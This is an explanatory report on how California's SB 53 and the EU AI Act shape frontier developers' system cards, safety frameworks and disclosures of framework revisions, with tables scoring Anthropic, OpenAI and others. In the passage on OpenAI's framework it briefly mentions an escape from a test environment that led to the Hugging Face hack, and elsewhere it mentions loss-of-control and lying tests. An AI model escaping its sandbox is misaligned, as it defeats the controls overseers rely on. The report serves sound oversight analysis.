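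Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. A single card is sensible if it states the restrictions and the remaining risk for each configuration. The case is harder when a developer later removes safeguards from a model that is already on sale. The developer might argue that it has not modified the model because the weights are unchanged. But California defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which is broad enough to include the filters around the weights, and removing safeguards could sharply increase the risk to the public.

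Opus 5.5 has a fast mode that produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly, at twice the price. If the model and safeguards are the same, adding a speed setting seems too small a change to require a report.

The EU differs from California on when a changed model counts as new. The European Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, published in July 2025, treat a provider's further development of a model after its main training run as work on the same model. An improved version may therefore require an updated Model Report, where California would expect a new transparency report. Under the guidelines, an outside company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original; California has no equivalent threshold.

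### What the EU requires

The EU documents in this table have different readers and contents. The first two concern models with systemic risk, and the other three apply to general-purpose models more widely.

| Document | Main contents | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Evidence that the model meets, or will meet, the systemic-risk threshold | European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting it or learning that it will |
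| Model Report, under the Code | Risks, tests, safeguards and the reasons for going ahead | AI Office | By the time the model goes on the EU market |
| Technical documentation | Design, training process, data, computing power, energy use and testing | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Ready at release, then kept up to date |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Abilities, limits and technical requirements | Those companies | Ready at release, then kept up to date |
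| Summary of training content | Main sources and types of training data | The public | At release |

The notification can come well before release. A developer usually knows how much computing power it has planned for a training run, so the two weeks may begin before the run finishes.

The EU deadline for the Model Report depends on when the model is "placed on the market", meaning first supplied in the EU for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity. A pilot limited to American customers would count as deployment in California but would not start the EU deadline. If even one of the first customers were in the EU, deployment and placing on the market would happen on the same day.

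The Code's seventh commitment requires signatories to describe the model and its intended behavior in a Model Report, and to justify in detail why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. That justification must include the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. Signatories must also explain how they decided to proceed, document their tests, and supply available reports from outside evaluators. They must give all of this to the AI Office without redactions, unless national security law requires them.

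A signatory can get up to 15 more business days to deliver the full report if it sends an interim version without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim version must include the justification for accepting the risks, so a company can postpone writing up its tests but must work out why the risks are acceptable before it releases the model. California's transparency report has no comparable extension.

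After release, a signatory must update the report when something materially undermines that justification, such as a new way to bypass the safeguards. It must generally provide an update for its most capable models at least every six months. Companies that have not signed the Code don't have to file a Model Report, but they must show the AI Office by other means that they have assessed and reduced systemic risks.

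The Code provides a standard form for the technical documentation, which signatories keep for ten years after the model goes on the market. The documentation includes facts that developers rarely publish, such as the computing power and energy used in training. The authorities see it only if they request it.

By contrast, anyone can read the summary of training content. The Commission's template covers the main public and licensed datasets, the use of customer data and of text generated by other models, and the most heavily used websites. Most companies must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content collected. The template doesn't require a list of individual works, so a novelist could learn that a developer had collected text from a certain site but not whether a particular book was in it. SB 53's transparency report does not cover training data, but AB 2013 requires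 a separate disclosure in California.

The AI Act also requires a machine-readable mark on AI-generated content. Help Net Security reports that Opus 5.5 includes watermarking designed to comply with the Act. A release team has to build the marking into the product and can't meet this requirement with a document.

### Filings on internal use

California does not require a transparency report when a company only uses a model internally, because the state does not count this as deployment unless a third party receives the model. Engineers might use a model this way for months before it goes on sale, having it write code, run experiments or help train its successor.

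California covers this period with a separate filing. Each large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risk from using its own frontier models inside the company. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer informs the office in writing of another reasonable schedule, and the developer must also send written updates as appropriate. Because the schedule does not depend on releases, a summary can cover a model that the company has not announced and may never release.

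Because the duty is to summarize "any" assessment, it covers only assessments that exist and does not require the developer to make one. A company that made no assessment during a quarter might conclude that it had nothing to send. The framework is supposed to prevent this, since the developer must follow the method it describes there for assessing internal use. An empty filing would be easy to question if the framework set a firm schedule, such as an assessment whenever staff gain access to a more capable model, but not if it promised assessments "as needed".

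Some of the evidence used for these filings is also used for a release. METR's work on Opus 5.5 addressed whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. The second question concerns internal use before release. A sharp acceleration would matter to the state because more capable models could arrive faster than the company could test them, and because AI systems would be doing more of the work with less human review. A developer could reasonably use one set of tests for both the filings and the release, but an assessment completed just before launch comes too late to inform the state about months of earlier use.

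### Mapping the Claude Opus 5.5 system card to California's list

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and published a system card the same day. The *System Card* (2026) refers to both the company's older Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to meet the new laws.

The ratings below focus on the card's cover and executive summary because the law requires conspicuous publication and most readers will start there. "Not at the front" means that the item is missing from the cover and the first page of the summary. It may appear later in the card, which would satisfy the rule on larger documents.

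| California's item | What Anthropic published | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | Address on the cover | Present |
| Way to communicate | No contact route beside the website address | Not at the front |
| Release date | Cover date of 22 September 2026, the same as the launch post | Present, though not labelled as the release date |
| Languages | No list | Not at the front |
| Output modalities | No list | Not at the front |
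| Intended uses | Areas of improvement, including coding, computer use and professional work | Thin |
| General restrictions | Mentions of a usage policy and of biological and cyber safeguards | Thin |
| Risk assessments | Chemical and biological weapons, AI research, alignment and cyber | Present; no mention of radiological or nuclear weapons at the front |
| Results | A conclusion for each area | Present |
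| Third-party involvement | One sentence at the front; METR's own account in the card | Present |
| Other steps under the framework | Safeguards chosen for this model | Present on safeguards; thin on who approved the release |

The card is strongest on results. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2). Its stated reason is that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and kept several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model. On AI research, the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in the card, and Anthropic saw no indication that it could develop novel offensive capabilities.

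The summary also includes unfavourable results. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Many of these results go beyond what California requires, since they concern harms well short of a catastrophe, but including them makes the favourable conclusions easier to believe.

The treatment of alignment risk is harder to rate. The summary rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report". California requires a summary of the assessments and their results for the model being deployed, but the cited report came out the month before Opus 5.5. The reference is acceptable if the card also explains why the earlier conclusion still holds for the new model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) gives part of that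 explanation. The model had the company's best scores to date on an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios, and Anthropic extended its alignment tests to longer tasks and to scenarios modelled on real incidents.

The only statement about third parties in the card's executive summary is that external testing was consistent with Anthropic's finding on AI research. METR's account, also in the card, shows the extent of its involvement much better. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and used five tasks for its capability tests. It drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to judge the model's alignment. A reader who saw only the summary could easily assume a broader check. A complete entry would also describe, in the same way, the role of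 Frontier Design, a second evaluator named in the launch post.

The simplest entries are the weakest. Anthropic evidently has the information, and other accounts of the launch contain some of it. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic designed the model for tasks including software audits, financial analysis and data collection. It also reports that most cybersecurity requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that biology researchers whose work the safeguards impede can apply for verification. Users would want to know these conditions, which belong in the entry on general restrictions. A short table at the front of the card, with a page reference for each of California's eleven items, would remove the doubt and take little effort to add.

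Anthropic will also have to keep the restrictions entry current. It describes its wider safety margin against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) as temporary while it works to make its filters block fewer harmless requests, and it plans to give verified security professionals broader access. After either change, the model would answer requests that it refused on 22 September, though its weights may be the same. Anthropic would then have to decide whether the change makes Opus 5.5 a "substantially modified" model.

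## What have companies published, and how well does it meet the requirements?

To satisfy the law, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate compliance framework and kept their older voluntary policy. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI instead revised the policy they already had. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public versions of these documents, and the table lists the latest version of each.

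| Company | Voluntary or only policy | Separate compliance framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Frontier Compliance Framework 2, 24 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 | None |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, 7 April 2026 | None |
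| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2026 | None |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, 30 June 2026 | None |

Microsoft's document shares its name with OpenAI's, but it is Microsoft's only framework.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six more companies with published policies: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA. Amazon's and NVIDIA's policies date from February 2025, seven months before California had a law. Both companies have revenue far above the law's threshold, so California requires them to publish a framework if they have trained a frontier model.

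DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral have no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). That does not prove a breach, because the state laws apply only above their compute and revenue thresholds, and a European company such as Mistral could have given a framework to the EU AI Office without publishing it.

### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

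Anthropic published its compliance framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before California's SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic presented it as its framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The company's older Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) remains voluntary and sets out what Anthropic considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

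In the compliance framework, Anthropic sorts models' abilities into tiers for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It added the manipulation tiers in March 2026 and calls them "nascent". It also describes how it protects model weights and responds to incidents, and commits to publishing a changelog and its reasons for the changes within thirty days of a material update.

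Anthropic's binding compliance framework covers more risks than its voluntary RSP. On its transparency hub, Anthropic says the RSP's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and manipulation come under the compliance framework. The legal definitions of risk probably explain the difference.

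However, the compliance framework is less specific about security audits than the RSP used to be. The 2025 RSP called for a sampling-based audit of whether security controls worked, and for periodic attacks on the company's systems by well-known outside experts. In the compliance framework, Anthropic says that its controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed" and gives examples such as penetration testing. Anthropic can therefore decide how often to test, how much to test and whom to hire.

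Anthropic's voluntary policy, the RSP, also still shapes its binding compliance framework. Anthropic updated the RSP on 8 July 2026 and revised the framework's threshold for automated research to match on 24 July. Between those dates, the two documents differed on one of the company's most consequential thresholds.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's complete frontier AI framework for California and, for the EU, the public summary of a fuller framework that OpenAI keeps under the Code. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. The document doesn't name New York or Illinois.

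Because of this double role, if the fuller EU text contains thresholds or procedures that the summary leaves out, a reader in California will see neither the missing material nor a note that it was redacted. OpenAI could answer that the omitted material belongs to a different document written for a different law, and California's section doesn't settle whether that is right.

OpenAI published this framework almost five months after California's duty began. The only earlier standing policy from OpenAI in Zhu's collection is the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote before SB 53 existed. That policy presumably had to serve as its framework in the meantime.

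#### What OpenAI commits to

OpenAI's central promise is that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. But it does not define "acceptable" as a probability or an amount of harm, and it decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A regulator could prove a breach fairly easily if OpenAI had recorded that a risk was unacceptable and released the model anyway, but would have much more trouble showing that OpenAI had judged the evidence badly.

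OpenAI describes three tiers of ability for each of cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the second weapons tier if it gives a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021. The fixed 2021 baseline is a good choice because if OpenAI compared each model with the AI tools already on the market, every release could look like a small step, however dangerous the tools had become overall.

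OpenAI defines the cyber tiers in words, though it calls them "measurable thresholds". It says it sets test performance levels in advance to indicate when a model may have reached a tier, but the framework includes neither the tests nor the levels.

The table compares the text with the ten matters in California's law.

| California's matter | What OpenAI provides | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Cites ISO 42001 and the US NIST AI Risk Management Framework as influences; aligns its security programme with four ISO standards | Clear on security, general elsewhere |
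| Thresholds | Three tiers for each of three risks; none for manipulation | Abilities clear, tests missing |
| Mitigations | Safeguards suited to the model and its deployment, "as appropriate" | Thin; not matched to tiers |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | A written justification, informed by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Partial; no final decision-maker named |
| Third parties | OpenAI "may" seek outside input | Described, with no commitment |
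| Revision | Yearly assessment, named posts that can propose changes, board-level oversight | Strong on the framework; no clear rule for when a modified model needs a new California report |
| Security of weights | Encryption, approval by several people, logging, staff screening | Specific |
| Incidents | Ways of detecting an incident and steps for handling it; the full plan is internal | Sound outline |
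| Governance | Responsible legal entities; further detail in the Preparedness Framework | Partly in another document |
| Internal use | Covers internal models "in some cases" | Thin |

OpenAI addresses all ten matters in some form, which probably meets California's requirements. But the passages on mitigations, third parties and internal use would be hard to defend under New York's stricter "in detail" wording.

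Measured against the EU Code, OpenAI's passage on manipulation is its weakest. OpenAI writes that it reviews the risk tiers for each category before accepting a risk, but it has set no tiers for manipulation and considers its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release often works better for manipulation than testing before release. That may be true of influence operations, where the harm depends on how many accounts someone runs and whom they target. But the Code still requires signatories to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and they need some standard for deciding.

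Even a description of current practice can become a commitment that outsiders can check. OpenAI states that it runs models in isolated environments with restricted outbound connections "by default". The escape that led to the Hugging Face hack does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke this commitment, because "by default" allows exceptions and OpenAI lists the measure as a protection against insiders. A lawyer reviewing the statement now would want to know whether it is true of every test environment.

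### Companies that revised their existing policies

**Google DeepMind** added coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment to its Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.0, from September 2025, is less clear about who makes decisions, because it assigns them to an "appropriate governance function" instead of naming the company's councils. After version 3.1 appeared, the Future of Life Institute still could not identify which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Version 3.0 also let the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already create, so a competitor's careless release could make a Google DeepMind release easier to justify.

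**Meta** commits not to deploy a high-risk model externally unless it has "strong additional evidence" that safeguards would withstand attack and reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The previous version of its framework ruled out release at that level. The new rule is more realistic about what safeguards can do, but its effectiveness depends on who judges the evidence. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Meta add an auditing mechanism and measurable thresholds.

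**Microsoft** now promises to discuss improvements to its framework at least every twelve months, rather than every six. In its changelog, it attributes the new schedule to alignment with "regulatory obligations". This small change shows the company treating a legal minimum as its target.

**xAI**'s document has almost the same title as the statutory term and takes its vocabulary from the EU Code. xAI applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" to each risk it has identified, with a margin of security. Its December 2025 text set a cruder criterion, requiring the model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs. This was a very weak standard, but anyone could run the test and check whether xAI had met it.

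### One document or two

A company may reasonably worry about smaller models than the state laws cover, or about other kinds of harm. OpenAI explains that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from those laws and does not depend on their compute thresholds. Having a separate document for legal compliance lets OpenAI pursue those concerns without leaving doubt about which promises the state can enforce.

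Having two documents also lets a company experiment, because it does not have to remove ambitious promises from the voluntary one to avoid a penalty. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing the new framework that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires.

The objection is that those extra practices may then be unenforceable. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 would prevent developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. Two months later, it removed from the RSP its unilateral commitment to pause development when its safeguards fell short. It explained the change publicly and at length, but the commitment was in the voluntary policy, so California had little ground to object.

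Putting the pledge in the binding document might not have preserved it, because a developer may also weaken a binding framework if it publishes the new text and a justification. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Only two of the four have separate compliance frameworks, so having a separate framework does not seem to explain why they backed away from these pledges.

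Readers also have to reconcile OpenAI's compliance framework with its voluntary Preparedness Framework. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, but the compliance framework uses numbered tiers and does not state which one corresponds to "critical". The compliance framework also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployment. It is unclear whether that reference makes the appendix binding. If it does, OpenAI cannot freely experiment with that part of its voluntary policy, and if it doesn't, the binding framework only partly describes governance.

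METR's example framework (2025) includes a key that shows which passages derive from the EU Code, which from SB 53, and which from neither. A company could use similar labels to keep its legal and voluntary commitments in one document. This would be easier for the public to follow but riskier for the company, because California requires developers to comply with their own frameworks and makes no exception for passages marked as voluntary.

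On balance, having two documents is defensible if the binding one contains every commitment the company relies on to argue that a model is safe to release. A product team can test this by checking that each safety claim in its latest system card is backed by a commitment in the compliance framework. By that standard, OpenAI's framework needs firmer passages on outside testing and on who makes the final decision.

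### How twelve frameworks scored in 2025

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of these documents. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria and gave quotations and reasons for each score.

The criteria come from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Under that approach, a company first states the most risk it will tolerate, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then chooses measurable signs of danger and pairs each with a measurable standard for its safeguards. For example, it might require that if a model passes a test of weapons knowledge, its filters must block a set share of dangerous requests. If the safeguards cannot meet the standard, the company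 pauses.

Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

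Governance has the most room for quick improvement, because other industries have long had risk officers, audits and board oversight. But the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Risk analysis seems to have a different problem, because even the highest scores were low and no company had a good method for the others to copy.

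Three other weaknesses ran across the industry:

- Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks they had not already listed.
- None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" often had no measurable meaning.
- For loss of control, companies tended to describe research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major actions, including pausing development, and that it was often unclear who could make or veto the final decision. They concluded that the frameworks were better at helping a company learn than at helping outsiders hold it to account.

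A score of 18% does not mean that a framework breaks the law. California does not require a numerical risk tolerance or an internal audit department, and a framework could lack both and still describe all ten matters. The low scores on risk tolerance matter more under the EU Code, which requires acceptance criteria. The low governance scores will matter more in Illinois once auditors start assessing companies' internal controls.

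The benchmark is also demanding, and the researchers who applied it were not fully independent of it, since three of the six had helped write the risk-management proposal from which its criteria came. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, that they checked whether a commitment was present but not how good it was, and that a written policy may not match what a company does. The peer ceiling is harder to criticise as unrealistic, because at least one company had already written each practice it includes. Even so, a practice that suits Google may not suit a start-up, and no company has shown that all the practices work together.

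The scores are partly out of date because the study came before both compliance frameworks, and six of the twelve companies have since replaced the policies they had in 2025: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. For example, readers can infer little from Anthropic's 34% about the framework that California can now enforce.

### A newer assessment

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its latest index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. They graded safety frameworks on how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. A separate grade for risk assessment covers the tests the companies ran on their flagship models.

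| Company | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The panel mainly criticised the frameworks for having "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds or independent audits, or do not say clearly who makes decisions. The panel urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and to assess the risks of internal use before granting wide internal access instead of afterwards. It found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. xAI replaced its framework on 30 June, after the panel's cutoff for evidence.

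Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai received a D- without having published any framework, which the index attributes largely to China's regulatory environment. The grades therefore measure more than the quality of a document. Each grade also averages the judgements of experts who were free to weight the indicators differently, so the gap between a C+ and a C is not very meaningful. The panel's specific criticisms are more useful to a company revising its framework, and they largely agree with what SaferAI's researchers found by a more mechanical method.

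### Have the laws improved the documents?

The laws have made companies write more and cover more risks. Anthropic and OpenAI produced new documents specifically to comply with them. The Future of Life Institute reports that the leading companies published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, and several now address manipulation or internal use of models.

Evidence that the commitments have become firmer is much weaker. Zhu compared revisions from before and after California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Before that date, 78% of material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, compared with 72% afterwards. The difference is small and based on a handful of companies, and AI models helped classify the changes. In the 2026 revisions by Meta and Google DeepMind, fewer than half of the material changes weakened existing commitments,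 and Meta also added 57 new ones. In xAI's June 2026 revision, more than half weakened them.

The index's previous edition, Future of Life Institute (2025), assessed the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had before the law applied, so the two editions allow another rough comparison. Meta's overall grade rose between them, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's stayed the same, and OpenAI's and xAI's fell. The overall grade also covers matters such as whistleblowing and, in the new edition, military use, so a lower grade does not show that a company's framework got worse.

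Even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to the state laws, because during the same period the EU's duties began, models became much more capable, and competition gave companies reasons to loosen their promises. Scoring the 2026 frameworks against the same 65 criteria would at least show whether they have improved since 2025. Zhu recommends that researchers state which version of a framework they scored and score the framework again whenever the company revises it.

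## What must a company disclose when it changes its framework?

California requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and to update it "as appropriate". Under the text enacted by the California Legislature, a developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new framework and a justification for the change within 30 days. According to Zhu, signatories to the EU Code must assess their framework at least every twelve months, attach to each update a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days.

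California doesn't require a developer to publish the outcome of its yearly framework review if it decides to change nothing. When a developer does make a change, the 30 days it has to publish it mean that the public framework can differ from the one the company follows. For example, a developer could adopt a weaker threshold on 1 March, release a model under it on 10 March, and publish the threshold on 31 March. Until then, anyone comparing the model's system card with the published framework would be using an outdated version. Anthropic sets itself a tighter deadline in version 3.4 of its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which promises that it will publish any update on or before the date it takes effect.

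The law doesn't define "material modification", as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) points out. Each developer therefore initially decides for itself whether it owes the public an explanation. Because the phrase refers to the framework as a whole, a developer might treat each of ten small changes as immaterial even if together they loosen the framework considerably.

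Zhu uses a narrower definition that a cautious legal team could borrow. It applies to individual commitments and counts a change as material if it alters any of the following:

- the scope of the commitment;
- the threshold or event that triggers it;
- who must act, or which outside party takes part;
- how strongly the company binds itself, for example "may" in place of "will";
- what the company discloses, and to whom;
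- what must happen after a given result.

### How much of each revision companies announce

Zhu's *Silent Revision* measures how much a reader could learn about a framework revision from the company's own account of it. Zhu collected every public version Zhu could find of twelve developers' frameworks (43 files), along with nine related documents and the companies' changelogs, announcements and redlines (marked-up copies that show each deletion and insertion). From the seven developers that had issued more than one labelled version, Zhu chose twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. A commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, however weakly.

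Four of the twelve pairs are xAI's, and xAI published no account of any of them. For the other eight, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. There were three possible answers:

- **Announced.** Meta's changelog stated that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
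- **Partially announced.** Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. In 2025 it removed the figure and the dates, and its announcement reported only that it had "sharpened" its definitions.
- **Silent.** OpenAI had promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. In 2025 it reduced this to a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions the change.

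If M is the number of material changes, S the number that are silent and P the number partially announced, the two rates are:

Strict silent revision rate = (S + P) ÷ M

Lenient silent revision rate = S ÷ M

The eight pairs contain 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced:

Strict: (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 252 ÷ 392 = 64%

Lenient: 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

Companies fully announced only the remaining 140 changes, or 36%. For about a third of all changes, a reader would know roughly where to look but would have to compare the old and new versions to find out what had changed.

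| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% |
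| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |

These rates depend on how finely one divides a framework. Companies tend to describe their changes by theme, so splitting one commitment into three makes them look more secretive. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

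xAI's lack of any account matters more for its latest revision, because California's duty was then in force. Zhu counted 44 material changes in the framework that xAI published on 30 June 2026, and found no changelog, post or other statement explaining them. If the law covers xAI and the revision was material in the statutory sense, a justification was due by 30 July.

Companies sometimes change a framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced this way. Most of the differences were trivial, such as corrected spelling. But in a file dated March 2025, Meta had deleted the words that applied its framework to models matching the frontier, so the framework covered only models that exceed the frontier.

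### Whether companies are quieter about weaker commitments

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. A change that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another counted as weakening it, but the share is still 70% without such cases.

Companies also announced weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), against 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54), and weakenings had the higher rate in seven of the eight pairs. On the lenient measure, the rates were 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to leave out a strengthening altogether as a weakening, but they described weakenings more vaguely. A reader with limited time can focus on checking the original text wherever a company writes in its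 changelog that it has "refined", "adjusted" or "sharpened" something.

This pattern doesn't show that anyone meant to conceal a change. Zhu suggests that changelog writers may simply be keen on the features they have added. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. They acknowledge that a company may have learned that an old commitment was badly calibrated, or may have changed what it publishes without changing what it does. But they object that when the company gives no reasons, outsiders can't distinguish these cases from a real retreat from its commitments.

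The study's main weakness is that no second human coded the data. Claude, Anthropic's model, made the first pass, and Zhu, who had written the coding rules and knew the hypothesis, settled the disputes. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed closely with the final codes on whether a change was material and on its direction. On whether the company had announced the change, their agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Independent human coders would be especially useful because 165 of the 392 changes come from Anthropic's own revisions.

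The strict rate is more robust than the lenient rate. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. Most of the disagreement was about whether a vague mention counted as a partial announcement, which doesn't affect the strict rate because it treats partial announcements as silent. Neither rate has a benchmark from another industry, so we can't tell whether 64% is unusually high for this kind of document.

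The study also cannot show whether California's law has helped. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. But one of those five was a revision of Anthropic's voluntary policy. On its face, the state's requirement to justify changes does not apply to that policy, because Anthropic has a separate framework to comply with the law.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

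Version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced version 2.2 on 24 February 2026. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to pause training if a new model reached the level that required ASL-3 security before that security was in place. Anthropic's promise in version 3.0 is much narrower. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

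The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals against which the company will grade itself. These goals are explicitly not hard commitments. The new version also adds Risk Reports, which assess Anthropic's models and safeguards together every three to six months. Outside experts must review a Risk Report in some circumstances.

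Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models reached dangerous levels, but the political climate had moved against regulation. It also doubted that a company could meet the highest security levels alone, citing a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable attackers "currently not possible".

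Anthropic's other reason was competition. It argues in the policy that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Yet Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment at a time when keeping it might still have put pressure on competitors.

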